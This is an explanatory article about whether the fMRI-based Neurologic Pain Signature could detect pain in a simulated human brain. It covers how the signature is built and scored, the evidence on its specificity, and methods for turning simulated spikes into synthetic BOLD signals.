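# Applying fMRI Pain Classifiers to Simulated Brains

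## What would it mean to use a brain-scan pain classifier on a simulated brain?

A pain classifier is a statistical model that uses a brain scan to estimate how much pain a person feels. Researchers build one by scanning volunteers, asking them how much a stimulus hurts, and fitting a model that predicts their answers from their brain activity. *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013) introduced a prominent one, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), a fixed map of weights that turns a brain scan into a single score. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain from its cells and connections. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and according to the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, scientists expect to need a few more decades. If they succeed, they may want to know whether a classifier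 trained on living people can detect pain in the emulation.

Suppose a laboratory is running an emulation of a human brain and stimulates the simulated nerves of its left forearm the way a burn from a hot metal plate would. The emulation cannot speak, perhaps because its builders never gave it a vocal tract or because the original scan damaged the language areas. Its operators can watch every simulated cell fire, and they want to know whether the emulation is in pain.

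### Why the operators would care, and why they might reach for a scan classifier

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the ethics of brain emulation in a 2014 paper. Animal emulations will probably come before human ones, and some researchers hope that virtual laboratory animals will replace real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's reply that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He therefore recommends a "better safe than sorry" policy: modellers should assume that an emulated animal may feel whatever the real animal would feel, and give it virtual painkillers or build it without pain systems. *Can software suffer?*, a Cision press release about the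 paper, describes a pressing need for modellers to guard against software suffering. Sandberg also warned that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to care for, so an emulation that cannot speak for itself is plausible.

Both of his remedies need some way of measuring pain. A modeller who gives a virtual painkiller will want to know whether it worked, and at what dose. In people, the NPS can be used to check this. When Wager and colleagues infused volunteers with remifentanil, a strong opioid, the NPS response to painful heat fell by 53 percent at the highest drug concentration. A modeller who wants to leave out the pain systems must first identify them, which is hard. The NPS draws on the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and several other regions, and some of these are active in many mental processes besides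 pain. Deleting them would therefore change more than the simulated brain's capacity for pain.

The NPS is attractive because it already exists and the operators could use it without first settling on a theory of pain. Wager and colleagues fitted its weights to the pain ratings of 20 healthy volunteers, then applied them unchanged to 33 new people. The score separated painful from non-painful heat with 93 percent sensitivity (the share of painful conditions it identified as painful) and 93 percent specificity (the share of painless conditions it identified as painless). Once the weights are fixed, the person being scanned does not have to say anything, and Wager and colleagues suggested that such signatures could one day help confirm pain in patients who cannot communicate. The operators might see an emulation that cannot communicate as a similar case.

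### Pain, nociception and emulation

The operators already know that signals of harm are entering their emulation, because they put them there. Pain scientists call the nervous system's processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli nociception, and they distinguish it from pain. In *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) report that the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) now defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies real or threatened tissue damage or resembles the experiences that do. Nociception can occur without pain, as it may in a patient under general anaesthetic, and the IASP warns against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. If the operators trace the burn signal up the simulated spinal cord, they have therefore established nociception but not pain.

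The IASP's 2020 definition of pain fits an emulation that cannot speak better than its 1979 definition did. The 1979 definition covered experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, which seemed to require speech. The task force that revised it considered newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and animals. It dropped the phrase and added a note that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain. An emulation has no tissue to damage, so only the clause about experiences resembling those associated with tissue damage could cover it. The task force was not thinking about software, and its definition leaves open whether a computer model can have experiences at all.

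"Emulation" also needs a tighter definition, because people often use it interchangeably with "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows a distinction that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might write convincingly about a burnt hand in the diarist's style, but nothing in it corresponds to the diarist's insula, so a brain-scan classifier would have no brain regions to analyze. Applying the classifier to an emulation at least makes sense, because an emulation has parts that correspond to the parts of a brain.

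Zanichelli and colleagues stress that whether a model counts as an emulation is a separate question from how accurate it is. Work on mammals is still at the proof-of-concept stage, including simulations near human scale that use greatly simplified neurons.

### What a scanner records and what an emulation exposes

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond, and influence one another at synapses, the junctions between cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the kind of scan the NPS uses, detects neither. When neurons in a region become more active, the vessels around them deliver more oxygen-rich blood, a process called neurovascular coupling. Haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* therefore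 treats BOLD as a correlate of neural activity rather than a measure of it.

An fMRI scan is far coarser than a brain emulation. It divides the brain into voxels, small cubes typically several millimetres wide, and gives one value for each. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the number of brain cells in a voxel at a million or so. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in a single cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is also about one cubic millimetre, smaller than a typical voxel. An emulation would hold a separate value for every cell and synapse in a voxel, and fMRI would reduce them all to one number.

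fMRI is also coarse in time. The main BOLD response peaks four to five seconds after a stimulus, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, and a whole-brain scan takes a couple of seconds. An emulation running in one-millisecond steps would pass through about 2,000 states between one scan and the next.

*What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) gives reasons to doubt that a scan is just a blurred picture of the spikes, and that anyone who has the spikes has everything the scan contains. The BOLD signal can fail to distinguish excitation (input that makes neurons more likely to fire) from inhibition (input that makes them less likely to), since both use energy. It also responds strongly to neuromodulation, the slow chemical adjustment of whole circuits that goes with arousal or attention, and a scan cannot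 easily separate this from the specific work a region is doing. In monkey experiments that Logothetis describes, the BOLD signal stayed at full strength in cases where spiking was entirely absent but electrical signs of synaptic activity remained clear.

The emulation also has gaps. Its operators have full observability, meaning they can read every variable in the model at every time step, but a variable is in the model only if someone put it there. In a very detailed model, the variables could include ion concentrations and receptor densities, which Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, count among those that characterise a brain's state. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current models mostly omit neuromodulation, and nobody yet knows how much glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) matter to a faithful emulation.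 A modeller interested in thought and behaviour might reasonably leave out blood vessels.

In a living brain, neurons increase local blood flow partly through glial cells, and neuromodulation can strongly drive the blood response. An emulation could therefore reproduce the original brain's spikes very well and still lack much of what determines the signal that the NPS classifier uses.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

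An operator who asks whether the classifier "works" on an emulation may be asking whether anyone can compute the score, whether the score would mean what it means in people, or whether a meaningful score would show that the emulation feels anything. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

An emulation produces no BOLD signal, so researchers would have to calculate one using a forward model, a set of equations that predicts what an instrument would record from given neural activity. The output would be synthetic BOLD. Neuroscientists already do something like this on a small scale. In *Context-Dependent Functional Diversity of Dorsomedial Posterior Parietal Neurons* (2026), a study of macaques watching video clips, researchers reduced the spikes of single neurons to the scanner's slower sampling rate and spread them out in time using a standard blood-response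 curve, so that they could compare each neuron with the BOLD signal across the brain. If an emulation's regions line up with those of a human brain, a similar calculation over all its neurons would produce a map the NPS could score. Producing a score is not much of an achievement by itself, because the NPS is a weighted sum over voxels and returns a number for any map of the right shape, including a map of random noise.

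An NPS score can be used as a measure of a person's pain because Wager and colleagues found that it rose and fell with the pain people reported. They tested healthy volunteers, applying heat to the forearm, in particular scanners. The best cut-off between painful and painless was 1.40 on their first scanner, and they re-estimated it at 1.32 for a second one with a stronger field. Moving from a living brain to synthetic BOLD is a much larger change, so the score may not keep its meaning. Machine-learning researchers use the term "domain shift" for this kind of mismatch between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on.

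Suppose the operators apply the burn signal and get a score of 0.4, well under either cut-off. The emulation may be free of pain, but it is also possible that the forward model has the scale wrong or that the missing neuromodulation has flattened the response. The emulation might also process pain in an unusual way, and Wager and colleagues accept that even in human patients a signature like theirs could not rule out pain with an abnormal neural basis. To decide between these explanations, the operators would need independent evidence of pain to check the score against. For the NPS, that evidence was the volunteers' own reports, which the operators lack.

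**Showing that something is felt.** Even if a high score picks out the same processes in the emulation that go with reports of pain in people, the emulation might feel nothing. Wager and colleagues took it for granted that their volunteers could feel pain, and their study did not test it. Raja and colleagues recount that the philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea pressed a related point on the IASP task force, that what it is to be in pain is a separate question from how to tell that someone is in pain. The NPS is an attempt to answer the second question for creatures whose capacity for pain is not in dispute.

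Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation has that capacity. Some hold that the right computational organisation is enough for experience, whatever the hardware, so a sufficiently faithful copy of a brain in pain is in pain. Others hold that experience depends on the biology itself, in which case the copy's scan could match a burned person's voxel for voxel while the copy felt nothing. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises a philosophical paper's argument that if two creatures could behave identically while only one of them was conscious, nobody knows much about which things are conscious. Both camps would predict the same NPS score for a given emulation, so the score is not evidence for either view. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone will not resolve the matter, and that people may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether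 it is in pain, though a faithful copy of a person in pain would presumably say yes on either view.

Operators who follow Sandberg's policy do not have to wait for that argument to end, because they already treat the emulation as something that may feel pain. But the policy does not tell them when the emulation is in pain, how bad the pain is, or whether the virtual painkiller has taken effect. To find out, they need a classifier score that means the same thing for an emulation as it does for a human brain.

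## How does the Neurologic Pain Signature produce a pain score, and what does the score track?

Wager and colleagues built the NPS from fMRI scans of 20 people, taken while the researchers heated the skin of each person's left forearm. They used four temperatures, set separately for each volunteer. The lowest felt warm but harmless (41°C on average), and the other three matched the volunteer's ratings of 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale (about 43, 45 and 47°C). Each volunteer had 12 trials at each temperature. A trial consisted of an eight-second warning, ten seconds of heat, and four seconds to recall and rate the heat.

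### From scans to weights

A session like this produces a long, noisy series of BOLD values for every voxel. To turn these series into an activation map, researchers fit a general linear model to each one. They first predict the signal a voxel would produce if it responded to the heat, using a block that switches on and off with the stimulus, delayed and smoothed by a standard blood-response curve. They do the same for the warning and rating periods. They then scale the predicted signals so that their sum is as close as possible to the recorded signal. The scale factor for the heat is the voxel's value in the activation map. A negative value means that the voxel's signal dropped below its baseline during the heat.

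Wager and colleagues kept only the voxels in regions they had picked beforehand with NeuroSynth, a database that pools published brain-imaging results. They averaged the trials at each stimulus strength, which gave four maps and four mean ratings per person, or 80 maps in all. Each map had far more than 80 voxels, and ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more weights to estimate than data points. Neighbouring voxels also carry nearly the same signal, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate.

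The team's solution was LASSO-PCR, short for LASSO-regularised principal components regression. Principal components analysis replaces the voxels with a smaller number of patterns, each describing a way in which many voxels vary together across the maps. A map then becomes a short list of numbers, one for how strongly it expresses each pattern. A regression predicts the pain ratings from these numbers, using the coefficients b that minimise

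Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ Σ |b|

The second term is the LASSO penalty, and λ sets its strength. Because every non-zero coefficient adds to the penalty, patterns that contribute little to the prediction get a coefficient of zero. Multiplying each remaining pattern by its coefficient and summing the results gives the NPS, a map with one weight per voxel.

With so many voxels, a model can fit its training data well but predict poorly for new people. The researchers therefore predicted each of the 20 people's ratings using weights fitted on the other 19. The predictions were off by an average of 0.96 points on the nine-point scale and correlated with the actual ratings at 0.74.

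The weights are positive in the thalamus, the middle and posterior insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the mid-cingulate cortex, several of which receive nociceptive signals from the spinal cord. They are mostly negative in areas such as the posterior cingulate cortex, where activity tends to fall during pain. A patch of the right primary visual cortex also has positive weights. The regression could assign a weight to any preselected voxel that helped predict the ratings, whether or not that voxel plays a part in pain.

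### The arithmetic of a score

To score a new activation map, researchers multiply each voxel's value by its NPS weight and add up the products. Mathematicians call this a dot product:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the brain had only three voxels, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. A painful burn produces the map (2, 1, −1), which scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.5. The third voxel became less active, which raised the score because its weight is negative. Harmless warmth produces the map (1, 1, 0.5), which scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7.

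Researchers can interpret these scores in two ways. They can compare each score with a fixed threshold. The best threshold in the first study was 1.40, so the burn counts as painful and the warmth does not. They can also use a forced choice, taking two maps from the same person and labeling the one with the higher score as more painful. Here that is the burn, which scores 0.8 higher.

The two methods respond differently when the scale of the maps changes. If another scanner halved every value, the burn would score 0.75 and the warmth 0.35. Both scores would fall below 1.40, so the fixed threshold would miss the burn, but the forced choice would still identify it correctly. The fixed threshold can also mistake warmth for pain. Doubling the warm map to (2, 2, 1) raises its score to 1.4, exactly the cut-off, although only the strength of the pattern has changed.

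Published NPS scores differ in scale by far more than a factor of two. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports mean NPS responses between 0.043 and 0.122 for pain or discomfort in the gullet, stomach and rectum. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, 2021) reports values between about 13 and 70 for tasks that involved no painful stimulus. A cut-off of 1.40 would be useless in either case. Harrison and colleagues point out that BOLD measures relative change and that researchers cannot yet equate its absolute size across studies. In the visceral studies, forced choice still identified the unpleasant condition in 87 to 100 percent of participants.

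Some researchers avoid the problem by dividing out the overall strength of the map. The result, called cosine similarity, measures only how closely the map's pattern matches the weights. In the toy example, it is 0.99 for the burn and 0.76 for the warmth. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* used this measure to compare babies with adults. Its drawback is that halving or doubling a map doesn't change the value, so two burns with the same pattern get the same value even if one produces twice the activity of the other.

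Operators of an emulation could not use the 1.40 threshold, because their synthetic BOLD signal would be in whatever units the forward model produced. They could still run the emulation once with a burn and once with mild warmth and compare the two scores.

### The four studies of 2013

Wager and colleagues reported the first 20 volunteers as study 1 and tested the weights on three more groups, for a total of 114 people. The table gives their main comparisons. The forced-choice column gives only one figure per comparison because sensitivity and specificity are the same in that test.

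| Study | Comparison | Fixed threshold (sensitivity / specificity) | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 people) | Painful heat and harmless warmth | 95% / 95% | 100% |
| 1 | Painful heat and anticipating it | 100% / 99% | 100% |
| 1 | Painful heat and recalling it | 95% / 94% | 100% |
| 2 (33 people) | Painful and non-painful heat | 93% / 93% | 100% |
| 2 | Clear pain and heat near the pain threshold | 88% / 85% | 100% |
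| 2 | Strong and mild harmless warmth | 56% / 100% | 100% |
| 3 (40 people) | Painful heat and warmth | 85% / 78% | 93% |
| 3 | Painful heat and a picture of an ex-partner | 85% / 73% | 95% |
| 3 | Pictures of an ex-partner and of a friend | 27% / 88% | 56% |
| 4 (21 people) | Painful heat and warmth, before the drug | 90% / 81% | 90% |

The fixed-threshold figures for studies 1 and 2 are somewhat inflated because the researchers used, for each comparison, the cut-off that produced the fewest errors on the same data. The best cut-off was 1.40 for telling pain from warmth in study 1, but 0.36 for telling pain from anticipation. The emulation that scored 0.4 in the earlier example would be classified as free of pain under the first cut-off and in pain under the second. The researchers applied the 1.40 cut-off from study 1 to study 3 and to the trials before the drug in study 4. Specificity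 in the comparisons there that involved painful heat was between 73 and 81 percent, which is a better guide to how a fixed threshold performs on new people.

Study 3 tested whether the NPS responds to distress in general. Its volunteers had recently gone through a romantic breakup and still felt intensely rejected. They looked at pictures of the ex-partner and of a close friend, and in other trials felt painful heat or mild warmth. Volunteers reported similar amounts of negative feeling from the rejection and the painful heat, and both activated many of the same brain regions. The NPS score was much higher for the painful heat, and it distinguished pictures of the ex-partner from pictures of the friend no better than chance. However, the 1.40 cut-off still classified 27 percent of volunteers as being in pain while they looked at the ex-partner.

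In Study 4, volunteers received remifentanil twice, at doses that relieved pain without sedating them. They knew they were getting the drug during one infusion, and the researchers told them they were getting none during the other. The fall in the NPS response tracked the estimated concentration of the drug in the brain, with no detectable difference between the two infusions. Forced-choice accuracy in distinguishing painful heat from warmth dropped from 90 percent before the drug to 76 percent at the drug's peak concentration, as one would expect if the painful heat hurt less.

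Strong warmth had a higher score than mild warmth in every volunteer, although neither hurt. A forced choice can therefore identify which of two stimuli produces more of whatever the NPS responds to, but it cannot show that either is painful. Wager and colleagues concluded that the signature mainly reflects felt pain but also, to some degree, the overall intensity of stimulation. Higher scores went with higher ratings across painful trials in study 2 even after they statistically removed the effect of temperature, which supports the link to felt pain. After the same adjustment, the score did not predict how warm the heat felt in harmless trials.

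### Single trials, repeat scans and differences between people

The 2013 accuracies come from maps that average several trials, sometimes dozens. In *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022) pooled 15,940 single trials from 295 people in eight studies, none of which supplied data used to build the NPS.

Within a person, the score rose with reported pain in all eight studies. Han and colleagues report a "very large" effect, with a Cohen's d of 1.45. Cohen's d is an average divided by its standard deviation, and here it measures how consistently the correlation between score and pain was positive from person to person. The correlation itself was modest, averaging between 0.14 and 0.35 depending on the study, so the score accounted for roughly 2 to 12 percent of the trial-to-trial variation in a person's ratings.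 The score from one scan of one burn is therefore a weak indicator of how much that burn hurt. Averaging many trials removes much of the noise, which helps to explain why the 2013 figures look so much better.

The NPS does worse at comparing people, because someone with a higher average score does not reliably report more pain. The correlation between people's mean scores and their mean ratings was significant in only one of the eight studies, which was the smallest, with 17 participants. Han and colleagues conclude that the NPS is no substitute for reports in determining who hurts more. Part of the reason may be that Wager's team, when building the NPS, adjusted the temperatures until every volunteer gave about the same ratings, so their data held little information about why some people are more sensitive than others.

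The scores are nevertheless fairly stable. Han and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements perfectly preserve the differences between people and near 0 when they do not preserve them. It was 0.84 between the two halves of a single session, with about 70 trials per person, and 0.74 between sessions about five days apart, with 30 trials. In a group with back pain, scanned a month apart with five trials each, it was 0.46. The small number of trials probably lowered this last figure as much as the month between scans did, since Han and colleagues found that excellent reliability within a day took at least 60 trials. The differences between people's scores therefore reflect lasting features of those people or of how their brains appear in a scanner, but apparently not how much pain they report.

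Brain scans hold some information about who is more sensitive to pain. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined six datasets with 1,046 people from China, the United States and South Korea. Among 399 people who received laser pulses of identical energy, individual average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. People who gave higher ratings tended to have larger BOLD responses in the somatosensory cortices, insula, anterior cingulate cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. An earlier study of 101 people had not found this relationship in any single region, but Zhang and colleagues think such studies were too small. They estimate that reliable results need more than 200 people for a whole-brain search and more than 150 for training a predictive model. Their model's predictions correlated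 with pain sensitivity at between 0.20 and 0.56, depending on the dataset, so even at best they explained less than a third of the variation between people.

For an operator, this evidence favours comparing scores within a single emulation. Comparing its scores for a burn and for warmth over many trials resembles the comparisons in which the NPS has done well. The human evidence gives little reason to think that an emulation is in more pain than another because its score is higher.

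### Pain that the score misses

Thoughts and expectations can change how much a stimulus hurts, but NPS scores mostly don't reflect the change. Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, applied heat to 33 volunteers and asked them in some runs to imagine it as more painful than it was, and in others as less painful. The volunteers' pain ratings rose and fell accordingly. NPS scores rose steeply with temperature, but imagining more or less pain had no detectable effect on them. The change in ratings was instead associated with activity in a pathway connecting the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, regions involved in valuation and motivation. That pathway did not respond to temperature.

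Placebos give a similar result. In *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) pooled individual participants' data from many placebo experiments to see whether sham treatments lower the NPS response. According to Han and colleagues' summary, placebos lowered pain reports by about two-thirds of a standard deviation and the NPS response by less than a tenth of one.

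Woo and colleagues argue that something about the volunteers' pain itself changed in their experiment, and not only their reports of it. They point out that activity in the accumbens pathway predicted pain from trial to trial, and that animal studies tie the same regions to pain behaviour. If Woo and colleagues are right, a person can hurt more or less while the NPS score stays the same. If the volunteers had instead changed only their answers, to please the experimenter or because they thought they should feel better, the unchanged score would be a strength of the NPS. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (Mouraux and Iannetti, 2018) cites the experiment as proof that the NPS does not necessarily track subjective pain.

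In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) built a second signature, the stimulus intensity independent pain signature-1 (SIIPS1), to capture what the NPS missed. They took 6,740 single-trial maps from 137 people, statistically removed everything that the strength of the heat or the NPS score could explain, and fitted a pattern to the remaining variation in pain ratings. Some SIIPS1 regions, such as the insula and the thalamus, also belong to the NPS, but the two sets of weights are uncorrelated within those regions. Other regions, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, receive no known nociceptive input from the spinal cord. In the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, more activity generally went with less pain.

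In 46 people whose data were not used in the fitting, SIIPS1 explained 6.7 percent of the variation in single-trial ratings that nothing else in the model could account for, and the NPS explained 6.3 percent. In one of the experiments on expectation, volunteers learned to associate one sound with high pain and another with low pain, and then sometimes received the same medium heat after either sound. They rated that heat 5.08 on average after the high-pain sound and 3.42 after the low-pain sound. Changes in SIIPS1 accounted for part of the effects of expectation and of perceived control over the pain, but changes in the NPS did not.

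Together, the two signatures explained 22 to 30 percent of the trial-to-trial variation in pain, depending on the study. The rest comes from some mixture of scanner noise, inconsistent rating, and brain activity that neither signature captures.

Facial expression is another sign of pain that doesn't require speech. Picard, Kunz, Wager and colleagues tested whether existing pain signatures could predict how strongly volunteers grimaced during painful heat. The signatures could not, and the group fitted a separate one to predict facial expression. A map trained on ratings evidently captures the brain activity that accompanies ratings, and other expressions of the same pain may depend on different activity.

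A low NPS score would therefore be weak evidence that the emulation in the earlier example was comfortable, even if every technical step had gone well. Fear or expectation could be making a mild stimulus hurt badly, and the score might reflect little of that added pain.

### Responses without pain

The NPS would also fail if it gave a high score when nothing hurts. It has usually responded weakly or not at all to the many unpleasant but painless conditions researchers have tested, including warnings of coming pain, disturbing pictures and the sight of other people's injuries. Mouraux and Iannetti argue that these were the wrong comparisons, because the NPS may respond to any salient event on or in the body, painful or not. A burn is highly salient, meaning that it seizes attention and demands action, while mild warmth does neither. A picture of an ex-partner may well seize attention, but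 it does not touch the body. They argue that only a comparison with painless stimuli that are equally salient, unpleasant and important to the person could rule out salience as the explanation.

Harrison and colleagues came close to running that test. They used a shape on a screen to warn 40 volunteers that they would soon have to breathe through a resistance, which left them short of breath. In another task, the volunteers tapped their right thumb against their fingers. The breathlessness, the wait for it, and the tapping all raised the NPS score reliably above zero. Tapping had the largest effect (d = 1.44, compared with 0.90 for breathlessness), although it was neither painful nor frightening. A second group of 19 people, on a different scanner, showed the same response to breathlessness and to the wait for it.

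This second group also received remifentanil. Their NPS response to breathlessness fell from 37.8 to 12.8. The overall drop narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), but the drops in several of the signature's main regions were significant. A virtual painkiller that lowers an emulation's score might therefore be acting on something other than pain.

Neither group felt painful heat in these experiments, so we can't tell whether tapping scored a tenth as high as painful heat would have, or just as high. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies include several levels of real pain for comparison. Their result does rule out treating any NPS score above zero as a sign of pain. It only partly fits the salience argument, because tapping one's fingers on instruction is not alarming. The common factor may be a readiness to act on signals from the body, roughly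 as Harrison and colleagues propose.

Mouraux and Iannetti report that Salomons and colleagues, in 2016, found a nearly normal "pain matrix" response in patients with congenital insensitivity to pain, who have never felt pain. The "pain matrix" is a loose name for the regions that painful stimuli reliably activate, including the insula, the cingulate cortex and the somatosensory cortices. If these regions respond in someone who cannot feel pain, activity in them is poor evidence that someone else can. But the finding, as they describe it, concerns whether the regions became active, while the NPS depends on the pattern of activity inside them.

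In a later case that did involve the NPS, McDermott and colleagues in 2019 applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, to make the skin more sensitive to pain. According to Han and colleagues, the NPS responded in healthy people but not in one person born with a mutation affecting Nav1.7, a sodium channel. It is hard to tell whether this result supports the NPS, because nociceptive nerves rely on that channel and the mutation probably stopped the harm signal before it reached the brain. The NPS would then have failed to respond whether it tracks felt pain or only the arrival of nociceptive signals.

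Defenders of the NPS rely heavily on the argument that a weighted pattern can be specific to pain even if every region it covers also responds to other things. In the toy example, the painful map (2, 1, −1) scored 1.5. Reversing its values to (−1, 1, 2) lowers the score to −0.6 but leaves the average unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at the region's overall activity would see no difference. Wager and colleagues checked for something like this in study 3, where rejection had activated the anterior insula, the cingulate cortex and the secondary somatosensory cortex. Using the weights from one region at a time, they could tell heat from warmth or rejection with 78 percent accuracy on average. When they compared the ex-partner and friend conditions, accuracy was 58 percent, no better than chance.

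Mouraux and Iannetti do not dispute that pain could depend on a pattern. The eye similarly distinguishes a whole spectrum of colours with three kinds of receptor, none of which is specific to a single hue. But they argue that a pattern needs the same proof as a region. Researchers have to show that it appears when people are in pain and is absent in painless conditions that resemble pain in every other respect. On the evidence so far, the NPS passes this test for social rejection, unpleasant pictures and other people's pain, but at least partly fails it for breathlessness and finger movement.

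Harrison and colleagues suggest counting a high total as pain only if the NPS pattern also appears in certain key areas. They propose the dorsal posterior insula, an early cortical destination for nociceptive signals, where none of their conditions raised the NPS response. Mouraux and Iannetti are sceptical of that region too. Electrodes inside the human insula have recorded largely similar responses to painful and equally salient painless stimuli, even in the dorsal posterior part, and one patient with extensive damage to the insula on both sides could still feel pain.

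Iannetti also co-wrote the 2025 study of pain sensitivity, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the same 399 people painful laser pulses, touches, sounds and flashes. All four activated largely the same regions, as the salience argument predicts, but the areas where more sensitive people had stronger responses overlapped little between pain and the other senses. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the areas for pain overlapped with those for touch by 0.18, with those for sound by 0.01 and with those for sight by 0.006. Some of that separation may be a statistical artifact, because very few areas reached significance for sound and sight. Still, it suggests that BOLD responses in the shared regions contain information that is more closely tied to pain than to attention in general. The study doesn't show whether the NPS weights use that information, because Wager's team fitted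 them to changes within people rather than differences between them.

Mouraux and Iannetti allow that a marker may be useful before anyone settles these questions. Pupils widen in pain, often in proportion to how bad it is, so a doctor could use pupil size to measure pain without believing that wide pupils cause it. A practical marker has to vary with pain but not with anything else that is likely to change where people use it. The NPS does this reasonably well for healthy volunteers with a heated forearm. It may do so partly by responding to things that usually accompany pain, such as alertness or the urge to pull the arm away. An emulation without some of the brain's arousal or motor systems might lack these responses, and its score could then be low even if a burn hurt badly.

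## How can simulated spikes be turned into a signal the classifier can read?

The NPS takes a BOLD response for every voxel as input, but an emulation has only spikes, synaptic currents and whatever else its builders included. Its operators have three options. They could average the firing rates in each voxel and multiply those averages by the NPS weights. They could compute synthetic BOLD from the neural activity and treat it like scanner data. Or they could discard the weights and train a new classifier on the neural activity itself.

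A new classifier could use everything the emulation exposes, but training it would require examples of neural activity paired with known amounts of pain. An emulation that cannot communicate can't provide pain ratings, and nobody can record every neuron of a living person who can. A new classifier would also lack the human evidence that researchers have gathered on the NPS since 2013. Giving the NPS either firing rates or synthetic BOLD would keep its existing weights, so that evidence might still apply.

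### Why raw firing rates give the wrong answer

Firing rates change several seconds too early for the general linear model that produces an activation map. Blood responds slowly, so the model uses predicted signals that lag behind the stimulus. Suppose some neurons are quiet during an eight-second warning and fire steadily through the ten seconds of heat that follow. If the predicted signals are simple blocks, each five seconds late, the warning block lasts until five seconds into the heat, when the heat block begins. Fitting these blocks to the firing rates gives the neurons a value of 0.5 for the heat, where it should be 1, and 0.63 for the warning, where it should be 0. The operators could fix this by removing the delay from the model.

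The mismatch in units is harder to fix. Wager and colleagues fitted each weight to BOLD responses, so it depends on both how strongly the blood in that voxel responds to neural activity and how that activity relates to pain. For example, two voxels might have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. If a burn produces BOLD responses of 2 and 1, and warmth produces 1 and 1.5, the burn scores 1.3 and the warmth 0.95. But if one unit of BOLD corresponds to one extra spike per second in the first voxel and ten in the second, the responses in spikes per second are (2, 10) for the burn and (1, 15) for the warmth. With the same weights, the burn scores 4 and the warmth 5, so the warmth would be wrongly chosen as more painful in a forced choice.

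A forced choice would still work if every voxel changed by the same factor, but we have no reason to expect that. Logothetis described monkey experiments with a strong BOLD signal and no spikes. In cases like these, a map of firing rates would show nothing.

### Choosing what drives the blood

To compute synthetic BOLD, the operators first have to decide which simulated variable makes the vessels widen, and modellers have chosen different ones. *On a framework of data assimilation for neuronal networks* (2022) uses the spike rate of a pool of neurons. *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling* uses the synaptic activity of excitatory neurons alone, while *Bridging functional and anatomical neural connectivity through cluster synchronization* uses the sum of excitatory and inhibitory activity. Another candidate is the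 local field potential, the voltage an electrode picks up in the tissue between cells, which mainly reflects synaptic currents in many neurons at once. An emulation would not contain this voltage directly, so the operators would have to calculate it from the sizes and positions of the currents.

Rosa, Kilner and Penny (2011), in *Bayesian Comparison of Neurovascular Coupling Models Using EEG-fMRI*, compared three models of how neural activity drives blood flow. In one, the firing rate of the main output cells drives it. In another, synaptic activity releases nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels. The third is a weighted sum of the two. Their nitric oxide equation treats currents into and out of a cell alike, so they add up instead of cancelling. If an operator summed signed currents instead, a very busy voxel could come out near zero. Maith, Dinkelbach and colleagues (2022), in *BOLD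 Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy*, call the choice of driving variable a critical open issue.

Once the operators have chosen a variable, they need one number per voxel at each time step. Maith and colleagues built a tool for this into ANNarchy, a program for simulating networks of neurons. The tool averages the variable over each population of cells in a region, and can express that average as a change from a resting baseline measured at the start of the run. It then weights each population's result by its share of the region's neurons and adds them up.

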